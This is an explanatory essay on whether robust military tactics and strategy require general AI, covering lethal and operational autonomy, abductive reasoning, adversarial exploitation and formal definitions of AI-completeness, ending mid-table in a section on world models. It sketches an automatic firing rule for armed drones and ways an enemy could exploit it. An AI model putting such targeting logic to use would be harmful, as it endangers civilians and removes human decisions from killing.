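# Does tactical and strategic ability require general AI, and what would that mean for autonomous systems?

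## What does it mean to say that tactics and strategy are AI-complete?

Some writers on military robots hold that robust tactical and strategic ability is AI-complete, meaning that a machine would need general intelligence to plan and fight well over many steps against a thinking opponent in the open world. If they are right, no AI without general intelligence could act independently of people for long, and the first AI that could would be comparable to a human commander.

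General intelligence is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. In a machine, it is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A narrow system is an AI built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing Go or guiding a drone to its target. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are harder to classify, because a single model trained on broad data can attempt many kinds of task but may not do all of them well. People informally call a problem AI-complete when they think it is as hard as building general intelligence itself, so that solving one would solve the other. "Robust" performance holds up in unfamiliar conditions and against opponents who look for weaknesses.

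### Where the term comes from

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete" (Alex_Altair and Costanza R, 2012, *AI-Complete*). The older term comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they take.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Suppose a delivery driver asks whether any route visits forty towns in under 1,000 kilometres. Finding such a route may take a long search, but you can quickly check a route by adding up its distances, so the question is in NP.

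The other ingredient is the reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a quick recipe that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Whoever can solve B can then solve A too, by translating first. Complexity theorists write this A ≤ₚ B, and they call B NP-complete when two conditions hold:

- B is itself in NP (membership).
- A ≤ₚ B for every problem A in NP (hardness).

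The driver's question meets both conditions, so a fast method for answering it would also work, after some translation, as a fast method for thousands of problems unrelated to driving.

The term "AI-complete" had no such exact basis. Nobody had defined the class of AI problems or shown how to convert one into another, and although later writers proposed formal definitions, ordinary use stayed loose. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from the late 1990s, Shapiro applied the label to several whole areas of research, including natural language, learning, vision and robotics, because he thought solving any of them would be equivalent to "producing a generally intelligent computer program". He argues that people have put virtually all human knowledge into language, or could, and that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be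 a complete intelligent system. He also argues that intelligent robotics is AI-complete because an intelligent robot must solve problems and learn to cope with new circumstances. In each case, he argues that doing the task in full draws on everything else a mind can do, which is a reason to expect a link with general intelligence but falls far short of a formal reduction.

Military strategy is not on Shapiro's list, but the term has an old connection with it. The usual reference for Montalvo's coinage is Mallery's (1988) *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a paper about whether computers should help to make foreign policy. It examined the expert systems of the day, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to a subject. These worked in small domains that hardly changed and that their builders could describe completely, but failed suddenly elsewhere, a weakness that researchers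 called brittleness. The RAND Corporation had already delivered one such system to the US Defense Department for simulating nuclear decisions between the superpowers, with a warning from its developers to use it only for study. Mallery concluded that applying AI to critical areas of national defence was ill-advised.

The label "AI-complete" has always been a conjecture, and its record is mixed. In 2012, Alex_Altair and Costanza R gave machine translation as a typical AI-complete problem, and large language models now translate routinely. This could mean that translation never needed general intelligence, or it could roughly fit the label, since good translation arrived with models that could do many other things.

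### Tactics, strategy and two kinds of autonomy

Picture a fleet of two hundred armed drones whose task is to stop an invading army from supplying its troops across a river.

Tactics are choices about how to win a particular engagement. Six of the drones find a fuel convoy guarded by one anti-aircraft gun. The tactical choices include whether to destroy the gun first, which side to approach from and whether to sacrifice a drone as a decoy.

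Strategy is deciding which engagements to seek, with what means and for what end. A strategist must decide whether the fleet should attack convoys at all or instead target the bridge or the depot behind it, and how many drones should stay back to protect their own airstrips. If the aim is to bring the other government to negotiate, sinking the only ferry that civilians use may be a mistake, even if it is an easy target.

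Lethal autonomy is a weapon's ability to select and attack a target without a person deciding on that attack. It can be very simple. In a 2013 discussion under the post *Near-Term Risk* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, one commenter sketched a swarm of rifle-carrying drone helicopters to accompany a foot patrol and wrote its firing decision as a single line of code. The drones shoot back if the system is armed, the sensors detect small-arms fire, the nearest friendly soldier's tracking beacon is more than a set distance from the source, and the estimated aiming error is below a set limit. Other participants pointed out that land mines already kill without anyone deciding on the particular death, as pit traps did in the Stone Age.

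Operational autonomy is a system's ability to place, supply, maintain and redirect itself without people. For the river fleet this means choosing airstrips, getting fuel and ammunition to them, repairing damage, and moving everything when enemy artillery can hit it accurately. Some of this is physical work that a narrow robot might well do, such as pumping fuel or swapping a battery. The rest is judgement, such as deciding where the fuel should be next Thursday, which depends on what the enemy will be doing then.

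Without an enemy, even the judgement might be routine. A planner could list the airstrips, the distances and the expected demand, and a program could find the most efficient arrangement. That would be close to a closed domain, a setting such as chess whose rules, possible moves and winning condition are fixed in advance. An enemy makes war an open domain, in which new kinds of event and action can appear and the goal itself may need interpreting. For example, the convoys may start to move at night, dummy trucks may appear, jamming may cut the radio links, and the supplies may start crossing on civilian ferries.

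### The argument as people made it in 2013

*Near-Term Risk* began from a talk in which the novelist Daniel Suarez warned about drones with lethal autonomy, and from the fear that such machines would let a few people dominate many. As a rough guess at the workforce behind a robot army, the post uses the combined staff of Microsoft and Boeing, about 270,000 people, which is 0.22% of the 120 million Americans fit for military service.

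A commenter whom others in the thread call Rolf answered that the author had confused lethal autonomy with operational autonomy. Rolf argued that a lethally autonomous robot is only a weapon whose operator is well out of range when it kills. People still have to load it, fuel it, launch it and point it towards the enemy, and someone still has to persuade them that the job needs doing. Rolf added that a Predator drone took more people to run than a fighter aircraft did. Another participant put the support staff at 168 for a Predator and 180 for the larger Reaper, compared with 100 for an F-16.

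One challenger objected that the comparison used different time spans. The figure of 168 people was for keeping a Predator in the air for 24 hours, whereas the F-16 figure was for one mission, and an F-16 can stay up for only three or four hours. That works out to about seven people per flying hour for the drone and something like 25 for the fighter, so the challenger concluded that a drone fleet of equal lethality would have *more* operational autonomy. That seems right about the amount of labour, but the word "independent" is ambiguous. A fleet that needs a third as many people is less dependent on people, which is what matters to someone worried about how few people could control an army. The claim about AI-completeness concerns a stricter kind of independence, the ability to carry on without any people, which such a fleet would still lack.

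One commenter then turned from labour to decisions, writing that machines able to kill without a human decision already existed and that the decision to kill was irrelevant. Nobody could yet program the choice of "where to put the robot, and its ammunition, and the fuel", so that it would be in a position to make that decision. The commenter argued that overlooking this confused tactics with strategy, and that an army could not run without strategic decision-makers. A commenter in a companion thread, *Killer Robots and Theories of Truth*, made a similar point about ethics, arguing that the decision that matters morally is to deploy a soldier with certain weapons and training to a certain place, well before anyone pulls a trigger, and that robots would not be making that decision for some time.

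None of this is yet about general intelligence, because a narrow program may eventually do a task that nobody can program today. A separate comment in *Near-Term Risk* made the link to general intelligence, in a list of five objections to a scenario in which an American president seizes power with a robot army. The third objection was that making plans and responding to circumstances for large groups of military robots "almost certainly requires AGI". The fourth was that robots would never be really independent of people before AGI. The commenter made both points in passing and gave no reasons for either, and the discussion moved on to maintenance costs and guesses about dates.

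### The argument in steps

The two comments, combined and filled out, form an argument with four premises and two conclusions. Nobody in the thread called strategy "AI-complete" or laid out the reasoning this way, and the second conclusion goes beyond what the comments stated.

1. To be independent of people for long in a war, a system must decide for itself where to place, supply, maintain and redirect its forces while an enemy works to defeat it.
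2. A system can keep making those decisions successfully only if it has robust tactical and strategic ability.
3. Robust tactical and strategic ability needs general intelligence.

*First conclusion (from 1, 2 and 3):* no system below general intelligence will be independent of people for long.

4. A system with general intelligence can do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can, including those that surround command.

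*Second conclusion (from the first conclusion and 4):* the first independent system will be comparable to a human in command.

The first premise mostly spells out what operational autonomy means in wartime. The second is plausible against a capable enemy but weaker against a feeble one, since a fleet could survive many poor choices if its opponents had no air defences. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the only support for it in the thread is the phrase "almost certainly".

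A machine that can site, supply and direct a fleet through a war already matches a human commander at those tasks. The second conclusion concerns the breadth that general intelligence would add. A human commander can also read a treaty, notice that an order makes no sense, guess what a frightened ally will do, and ask whether the war is still worth fighting. If the third premise is true, the first machine able to run the river fleet alone could do most or all of these things too. It would be comparable to a human commander only in that sense. The argument sets a minimum, so the machine might be far more capable than any general. The premises don't settle whether it would have anything like a general's loyalties or scruples.

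The premises also don't imply that general intelligence would be enough to make a system independent of people. An AGI with no machines to haul fuel and change engines would depend on people as much as any commander does.

### Three readings of "AI-complete"

The published definitions of the term do not agree, and the differences affect what one would have to show.

On one reading, **strategy needs general intelligence**, so nobody can build a robust strategist without building that intelligence into it. The Jargon File, a long-lived glossary of programmers' slang, uses *AI-complete* in this sense for problems whose solution "presupposes" the creation of a human-level intelligence, and describes them as "just too hard".

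On another reading, **strategic ability would give a machine general intelligence**. A machine that learned to fight wars well might pick up general ability along the way, or its owners might be able to present any other problem to it as a campaign, with a disease or a rival company as the enemy. The second possibility resembles a reduction in complexity theory, where one translates a problem into another that a solver can already handle.

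The remaining reading is that **both hold**. In 2012, Alex_Altair and Costanza R defined an AI-complete problem as one whose solution is "equivalent to" creating AGI, and LessWrong's wiki had this definition when the killer-robots thread began the following year. Shapiro states the two directions separately for vision, saying that interpreting an image may require general intelligence and that interpreting it correctly implies general intelligence.

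The claim that strategy needs general intelligence and the claim that it would give general intelligence both imply that robust strategy and general intelligence will appear close together, but they differ over which can come first. If strategy needs general intelligence, a strategist without it is impossible. If strategy only gives general intelligence, engineers might build a strategist by some specialized method, use it in war, and only later adapt it to medicine or law. Until then, an independent fleet would exist with nothing generally intelligent in charge of it, and the first conclusion would be false.

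Tactics and strategy are AI-complete in the strict sense only if both directions hold. In complexity theory the two hold together because every problem in NP can be translated quickly into the driver's question. Anyone with a fast method for that question therefore has one for all of NP, so nobody can have the first without the second. No one has shown how to translate an arbitrary cognitive task into a military campaign, quickly or slowly, so each direction needs its own defence. The membership condition also has a counterpart, which is easier to establish, since people show that general intelligence is capable of strategy.

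The third premise of the 2013 argument is only that robust strategy requires general intelligence. Neither conclusion depends on strategy being a way to achieve general intelligence. Someone who thinks that no amount of training on war would teach a machine medicine can accept every step, and will expect the general ability to come from somewhere else first. "AI-complete" is therefore a stronger term than the argument requires. Even this weaker claim would be false if anyone built a narrow system that commanded robustly.

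### How much rests on "robust"

Shapiro argues that vision is AI-complete "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough". Reading a number plate takes no general intelligence, but working out from a photograph of a cabinet meeting who is about to resign takes a good deal of it. Whether vision is AI-complete therefore depends largely on how broadly we define "interpreting", and whether strategy is AI-complete depends in the same way on how we define "robust".

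If it means only that the river fleet performs well for an afternoon, in familiar weather, against an enemy who behaves as the designers expected, then the third premise is false, or at least there is no reason to believe it. A fixed list of targets and a few rules like the one for returning rifle fire might be enough for that.

Now suppose it means that the fleet can cope with anything an enemy could arrange, for as long as the war lasts. The enemy might forge orders, propose a false truce, bribe the fuel supplier, introduce a weapon nobody has seen, or persuade a neighbouring state to close its airspace. A system that could deal with all of this would be generally intelligent almost by definition. The third premise is then true, but we learn nothing about war from it. Human commanders would also fail this test, since enemies regularly surprise and defeat them.

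The claim is most interesting when "robust" means about as reliable as a competent human staff over months of fighting, with the usual surprises of war. By that standard, the third premise could be true or false, and evidence can count for or against it.

"Robust" also has to mean the same thing in the second premise, which links independence to robust ability, and in the third, which links robust ability to general intelligence. The second is easiest to believe when the standard for robustness is low, because almost any independent system needs some resilience, but the third is easiest to believe when the standard is very high. A fleet patrolling a quiet border might run for weeks with modest resilience and no general intelligence, and many people would call it independent. To exclude that fleet, a defender of the argument has to say how long "for long" is and how hard the enemy is trying.

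The claim's defender has one good reply, which is that an enemy, unlike bad weather, studies a machine's weaknesses. Mallery illustrated the problem with stock-trading programs of the 1980s, which bet on any price trend that was gathering speed. A cleverer program could place bets to start a trend, draw the simpler programs in, and profit from the swing. An enemy could exploit the rifle-carrying helicopters in a similar way. Once it learned their firing rule, it could set off a rifle by remote control on the roof of a hospital, or keep a captured friendly beacon nearby and shoot in safety.

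*Killer Robots and Theories of Truth* discusses a proposal to keep robots away from unpredictable circumstances and from missions that might require background understanding. A commenter replied that an enemy who knew of this weakness would create such circumstances on purpose, and might have to in order to survive. An army therefore cannot choose how robust its machines need to be, because a capable enemy will keep raising the requirement. In practice, engineers would respond by rewriting the firing rule overnight. But then the fleet depends on the engineers, and how long it could last without them would depend on the enemy as much as on the machines.

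## Why might real strategy need general intelligence?

The 2013 commenter gave no reasons for claiming that directing large groups of military robots would require AGI. Scholars of war have since offered several, usually while arguing the slightly different point that armies should not expect software to replace their commanders.

### Explaining scant evidence

*We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) argues that war demands decisions based on abduction, whereas machine learning relies on induction. They hold that neither can replace the other, so more data or computing power will not make AI very useful for tactical or strategic command.

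Induction goes from observed cases to a general pattern, or to the next case. A staff that studies an enemy's recent operations to guess the next one is reasoning inductively, and its conclusion is never certain, however many cases support it. Abduction goes from an observation to something that would explain it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) recounts that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term for inference from an effect to a hypothesised cause. Gilbert Harman later popularised a close relative, inference to the best explanation, which means comparing several hypotheses and accepting the one that would best explain the evidence, though new evidence can overturn the conclusion.

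In the earlier example, a fleet of drones is trying to stop supplies from crossing a river. Trucks have crossed on each of the past thirty nights, so by induction they should cross again tonight. Then no trucks come for three nights. The drones' cameras also show fishing boats sitting low in the water on the way over and high on the way back. A staff officer thinks of three explanations: the enemy is withdrawing, the trucks have run out of fuel, or the supplies now travel by fishing boat.

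Choosing among the three can be plain arithmetic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies how plausible each explanation was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence, then compares the products. With some invented numbers:

| Explanation | Plausibility beforehand | Chance of this evidence if true | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy withdrawing | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 8% |
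| Trucks out of fuel | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 15% |
| Supplies moved to boats | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 77% |

Any computer can do these sums. It is much harder to put the boats on the list, or to see that a waterline matters. Hunter and Bowen's case is strongest here, because the record of the previous thirty nights contains no supply boats.

The idea for their paper came from a book by Erik Larson, a critic of claims about machine intelligence. TechTalks' *Abductive inference* gives a version of the argument in which machine-learning programs are engines of induction, which find patterns in examples and use them to map inputs to outputs. This fairly describes how such programs learn, but the way a system was trained does not determine which inferences it can perform afterwards. A child who learns long division by induction from worked examples can then divide numbers that were in none of them.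 Natural selection kept only what had already worked, yet it produced brains that can explain a waterline. Testing is needed to find out whether training on large amounts of text produces a system that can form explanations.

Hunter and Bowen submitted their paper in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the machines in their notes are mostly older ones such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Much of the testing came later. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on abductive tasks from 27 datasets. In one task, the models had to pick the explanation that best connects the beginning and end of a short story, and the four larger models were right 88% to 94% of the time. When the models had to diagnose a written medical case without a list of options, the best score was 66%. In some tasks, the model also chose which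 question to ask or which test to run next, which is roughly what people mean by forming and testing a hypothesis.

The models did worst at revising their answers as new evidence arrived. In 50 cases about cyberattacks, Salimi and colleagues released the evidence in four to six batches and asked after each one who was responsible. The models rarely abandoned their first answer. Of all the tasks, this is the closest to what a military staff does, and the result does count against the models. It probably understates what AI can do, though, since most of the eight models were small or mid-sized and the researchers had turned off their built-in step-by-step reasoning for these cases or set it to a minimum. Earlier research also mostly supports the sceptics. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that most previous studies found language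 models consistently worse than people at abduction.

Hunter and Bowen might say that such models only appear to perform abduction, because they reproduce explanations that people have already written down. This would hardly matter for the river fleet. People have smuggled goods in fishing boats for centuries and written about it at length, and a model that retrieves that explanation is as useful as one that derives it afresh. It would matter if the enemy did something unprecedented, which is rarer. Hunter and Bowen might instead point to the failure to revise. I think that is a better objection, but it concerns a problem of degree that better training might reduce, and they claimed that no amount of data or computing power could help.

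They could also define abduction more broadly. In the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College endorse the argument and define abductive logic as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". Commanders have to do that, but nobody can infer what is unknowable, so under this definition people have no method that machines lack.

### Deciding what the war is for

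Suppose the staff is right that the boats probably carry supplies. The fleet must still decide whether to sink them, which Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, treat as a separate kind of problem. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from available information, which includes recognising a face or translating a sentence as well as forecasting. They use "judgement" to mean deciding how good or bad each outcome would be.

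The numbers above show how the two fit together. Call the gain from stopping a supply boat *g* and the harm from sinking an innocent one *h*. With a 77% chance that a boat carries supplies, sinking it is worthwhile on average only if

0.77 × *g* > 0.23 × *h*,

which means that *h* must be less than about 3.3 times *g*. A government that counts the harm as twice the gain will sink the boats, and one that counts it as ten times the gain will leave them alone, although both have the same prediction. Better cameras might raise 77% to 95%, and the threshold would move to 19, but someone would still have to say how much a fisherman's life counts.

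Goldfarb and Lindsay add a point from economics. When something gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. Machine learning makes prediction cheap, so armies will make far more predictions, and each one needs a judgement about what to do with it. They therefore expect AI to make human judgement more important in war, including among junior soldiers. They sort military work by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is:

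| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay treat logistics as work for machines, whereas the 2013 commenter thought machines could not place the fuel and ammunition. The two views are compatible because Goldfarb and Lindsay are thinking of supply that peacetime bureaucracy has already put in order. Once an enemy is shelling the depots, the data become sparse and the choices harder.

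Goldfarb and Lindsay partly answer their own argument when they write that one act of judgement can cover many cases if people can define precisely which conditions call for which action. A cabinet could decide before the war that harm to civilians counts ten times as much as the gain from attacking a supply boat, and engineers could put that number into every drone. A machine might also learn judgement by studying thousands of cases that officers have already decided, but it would need some way to tell good answers from bad ones. Planning rarely offers one, because a plan that failed may still have been the best available. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* contrasts planning with identifying vehicles, where operators can in principle check whether the machine was right and retrain it if it wasn't.

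Another difficulty with using the 2013 argument to show that strategy needs general intelligence is that human generals don't choose their country's war aims either. A fleet that fought for a year in pursuit of a cabinet's written aims would be as independent as the argument requires. But it would have to apply those aims to cases the cabinet never thought of, such as a boat carrying both shells and wounded soldiers on the day ceasefire talks begin. To do that, it would have to understand what the cabinet was trying to achieve, and general intelligence might be necessary for this more than for choosing the aims.

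### Making a problem regular enough to automate

In a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay argues that plentiful data and clear aims come from institutions, the rules and shared practices that make people's behaviour regular. A ride-hailing company can automate its billing and route-finding because it has standardised maps and records of many earlier trips. War happens when shared rules break down, so AI works worst in the conditions that favour war.

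To make this more exact, Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave for a task that suits machine learning. War comes closest to meeting one of them, a tolerance for error, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss. It does badly on most of the rest:

- The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, but hundreds of factors interact in a campaign.
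- There should be a large set of comparable examples, but every war is different from the last.
- Goals should be clear and measurable, but war aims are disputed and change.
- The thing to be learned should not change quickly, but both sides keep innovating.
- The task should not need long reasoning from common sense and background knowledge, but most command decisions do.

Lindsay acknowledges that armies already use a good deal of AI. In his view, this is possible because military information systems work when an organisation has found a settled solution to a stable problem, and every war has some constraints. Geography, roads and shared customs all make an enemy somewhat predictable.

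The list fits programs that learn one task from labelled examples better than it fits general-purpose models. A language model can give a sensible answer about whether fishing boats might carry shells, even though nobody prepared examples of that question, because its training covered boats, smuggling and war. The conditions therefore look more like limits on narrow learning than on machines in general. They still apply to general-purpose models to some extent, because peacetime text cannot show whether a model's advice would work against a real enemy.

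Armies have spent centuries making war more regular, with drill, standard ammunition and fixed formats for reports. They could do more of this to suit their machines, and narrow automation would then be useful for more tasks than it is now, although an army can only regularise its own side.

### Knowing what will matter

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into what they called the frame problem. They wanted a program to reason in formal logic about the effects of actions. A programmer can easily state that refuelling a drone fills its tank. But it doesn't follow logically that refuelling leaves a bridge standing and the weather unchanged, so the programmer has to state that too, for every action and every fact the action doesn't change. With 50 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, this can take nearly 50,000 statements.

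Logicians later found compact ways to say that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Philosophers had meanwhile taken up a broader version of the problem, which is how a system can find the few pieces of its stored information that are relevant to a decision without first checking all the rest. Nobody can list the relevant pieces beforehand, because they depend on what happens. Lindsay similarly observes that in combat, people are often unsure which variables matter, as well as what values they will take.

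*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* warns against oversimplification by retelling an apocryphal story about the Vietnam War. Pentagon officials feed a computer everything they can count about the war, ask it when they will win, and go home. When they return, they find a card in the output tray that reads "You won in 1965." The computer in the story may have calculated correctly, but the officials had left out whatever was keeping the other side in the war because they couldn't count it.

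Lindsay's article also discusses David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automatic shield against missiles. Parnas argued that nobody can write fire-control software without making assumptions about the enemy's weapons and decoys, and that the enemy could change some of these on the day of battle. Other military software had the same defect, but programmers repaired it in the field. They flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war that lasted 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

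Strategy may need general intelligence because what matters to a campaign can come from anywhere, including a religious holiday, a high tide or a strike at a tyre factory. A system that knows only certain subjects will eventually miss something important. Avoiding this would require knowledge without such limits, and a system with that knowledge would be most of the way to general intelligence.

Human commanders can't write the list either, though. They notice things late, and they miss many of them. A machine should therefore be compared with people who usually notice in time, which is a lower standard than complete foresight. General-purpose models also handle the problem better than anyone could have expected in 1969, since they can bring up tides and holidays that no programmer told them to consider. But this doesn't support the view that a narrow system could do the job, because general-purpose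 models rely on their breadth to do it.

Defenders of narrow systems can argue that a machine may not need to understand what has changed as long as it can detect that something has. It could compare each situation with those in its training and, when the match is poor, stop and call for help. Engineers already build useful alarms of this kind. But a fleet that depends on a person for help is no longer independent, and if it flies home whenever the alarm goes off, an enemy could ground it by behaving oddly.

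### An enemy who looks for the gaps

Suppose a narrow system handles 98 of every 100 situations that arise by chance. Its 2% failure rate may be better than a tired officer's. But an enemy who discovers a situation it can't handle can create it repeatedly, pushing the failure rate toward 100% with no change in the software. As Goldfarb and Lindsay write, if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem." A good average record is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in war.

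Changing the problem can be cheap. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine recalls a system that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had built to detect people moving. Marines reached it undetected by turning somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes. (An amateur player beat a leading Go program with a similarly simple trick.)

The most direct reason to think that strategy requires general intelligence is that an opponent could exploit any human ability a machine lacks. A machine that can't follow a conversation could be fooled by forged orders, and one that can't guess at motives could be fooled by a false truce. McBride (2026), writing about business strategy, observes that strategic decision-making draws on a wide variety of cognitive abilities rather than one unified skill. If the same is true of war, a machine could have many such weaknesses, and it would need the full range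 of human abilities to have none.

But human commanders have exploitable weaknesses too. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the enemies of an AI-equipped army to target the people in it with disinformation, subversion and moral controversy, because human judgement will be so important. A commander with such weaknesses can still win if the opponent's weaknesses are worse, or if the opponent is slower to find the other side's.

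How quickly gaps are fixed may matter more than how many there are. If an enemy takes 20 days to find each new weakness and then exploits it until it is fixed, a one-day fix leaves the fleet exposed for 1 day in every 21, or about 5% of the time. A 20-day fix leaves it exposed half the time, and if no fix ever comes, the fleet stays exposed from the first discovery on. Because the drones run the same software, a trick that fools one will fool all two hundred, but one repair will protect them all by the next morning.

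A gap in a system's abilities doesn't have to be fatal, so the argument supports only the narrower claim that a system without people must itself repair whatever weaknesses the enemy finds. How general its intelligence must be depends on where it fights. A fleet that hunts submarines in mid-ocean will meet a limited variety of tricks, most of them involving sound and water. A force that occupies a city deals with rumours, lawyers, children, bribes and funerals, and an enemy there can use nearly anything that people understand and the machine doesn't. I find the argument convincing for the city and much less so for the ocean. Even in the city, it shows a need only for abilities whose absence an opponent can exploit, and general intelligence as usually defined includes many others.

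### Arguments that would rule out every machine

Some writers think no computer could ever command. The essay in Military Strategy Magazine describes, without endorsing, AI researcher J. Mark Bishop's view that computation can never produce understanding. Bishop relies on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers make sense, but the person doesn't understand them, and Searle holds that a computer running a program is in the same position. Bishop concludes that AI systems will always be prone to egregious mistakes and will never transfer knowledge freely between fields.

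Even if Searle is right that running a program doesn't produce understanding, it doesn't follow that a machine can't be good at strategy. His Chinese room thought experiment allows for excellent performance without understanding, because the room gives good answers. A machine that performed that well in war would be dangerous to an opposing army whether or not it understood what it was doing.

Hunter and Bowen make a similarly sweeping argument in the notes to *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, where they name undecidability as the biggest hurdle for military AI. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly. They cite a 2019 proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering can encode any computation, which means that no program can always work out who will win from a given position. War is presumably at least as complicated. However, nobody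 has shown that people can solve undecidable problems either, and people regularly win at Magic without being able to analyse every possible position.

If either argument succeeded, it would count against the claim that strategy is AI-complete. Even a machine with general intelligence would be unable to command, so the arrival of AGI would not bring an independent army with it. The view that people must set the aims of a war because only they have the authority to do so would also count against the claim, since greater intelligence would not give a machine that authority.

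The points about abduction, relevance, unforeseen cases and exploitable gaps are different because they concern things that people can do, at least tolerably well, and narrow systems can't. A machine with general intelligence would by definition be able to do them too. Only these arguments support the idea that general intelligence would be enough for command as well as necessary. Hunter and Bowen say in their notes that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it. But a reader who accepts their points about abduction and thinks such a programme is now under way should expect it to produce a machine that can command.

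## Is there a proof that multi-step competence requires general ability?

The arguments above that strategy needs general intelligence are informal, but computer scientists have also looked for proofs. Some turned "AI-complete" into a mathematical definition, and others worked out what an agent must know if it succeeds at long tasks. The best of their theorems show that an agent good at many multi-step goals must have a model of the environment in which it pursues them, which is much less than general intelligence.

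### Machines that may ask a person

A formal definition needs a class of problems that plays the role NP plays in complexity theory. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who wanted puzzles to keep automated programs off websites, counted an AI problem as hard if no current program could solve it and AI researchers agreed that it was hard. Under this definition, a problem stops being hard once a program can solve it.

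Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed something more stable, a model of computation that includes a person. It is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, that can also ask a human questions and use the answers. The model specifies which questions the human can answer and how long each takes, but not how the human finds the answers.

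The difficulty of a problem then has two parts, the human's work and the machine's. Suppose an air force has 10,000 photographs of a river and wants to find the supply boats. If a program discards all but 400 and sends those to an analyst, the analyst has 400 questions to answer. If a better program sends only 20, the machine is doing more of the work.

Five years later Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, used a similar idea to define AI-completeness itself. His "human oracle" can do anything that any human mind can do, so it has the pooled abilities of everyone alive. A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

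- The human oracle can solve it.
- A quick algorithm can convert every other problem that the oracle can solve into it.

He calls a problem AI-hard if some AI-complete problem converts into it, whether or not people can solve it.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a judge puts written questions to a hidden party and tries to tell whether it is human. People can pass it by definition. The test allows any question, and any problem that people can solve can be written as a question with a written answer, so the judge can ask it. Yampolskiy then extends the result to general question answering and to speech understanding, since software can read a written question aloud.

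Chess fails his test because a starting position can't hold enough information to encode most questions a judge might ask. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position can hold at most 237 bits, or about thirty letters of text.

Yampolskiy gives no reduction for military strategy. The nearest problems on his list are foreign policy, for which he cites Mallery, and common-sense planning. He offers both only as "strong candidates" that still need a proof.

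He shows that programming is AI-hard by setting the programmer tasks of the form "write a program that answers this question as a person would". One could construct a similar reduction for strategy. Suppose the river fleet's only route passes a checkpoint, where a guard radios the judge's question and shoots down any drone whose answer doesn't sound human. A machine that could win every possible campaign, including this one, could pass the Turing test. But the reduction works only because this campaign includes a Turing test, so it gives no reason to think that an ordinary campaign needs general intelligence.

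### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

Other theorems start from an agent's performance. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks must have an internal representation of its surroundings. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by watching and reacting, without any internal representation.

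Researchers use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and video generators (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Richens and colleagues mean only a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each result.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, *P*. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. For example, the states of a supply drone could be the places where it can be. When it leaves the depot by the direct route, it arrives at a forward airstrip with probability *P*. Otherwise the wind forces it down somewhere else, and it can make its way back to the depot.

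Each of the agent's goals is made up of sub-goals that it must achieve in order. A sub-goal is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. The goal "collect batteries, deliver them to the airstrip, return to the depot" has three sub-goals, so its depth is 3. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer", where achieving either is enough.

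The last ingredient is the failure rate, *d*, which limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent in the same environment. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with *d* = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The agent must stay within this limit for every goal up to some depth *n*.

The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose the drone must try the direct route ten times, returning to the depot after each attempt. With its very first action, it has to commit itself to one of two outcomes: that at most *k* of the ten attempts will succeed, or that more than *k* will. After that it has nothing left to decide except how to get back to the depot, so its chance of success depends on having picked the likelier outcome. If *P* is really 0.7, the chances are as follows:

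| *k* | At most *k* arrivals | More than *k* arrivals | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
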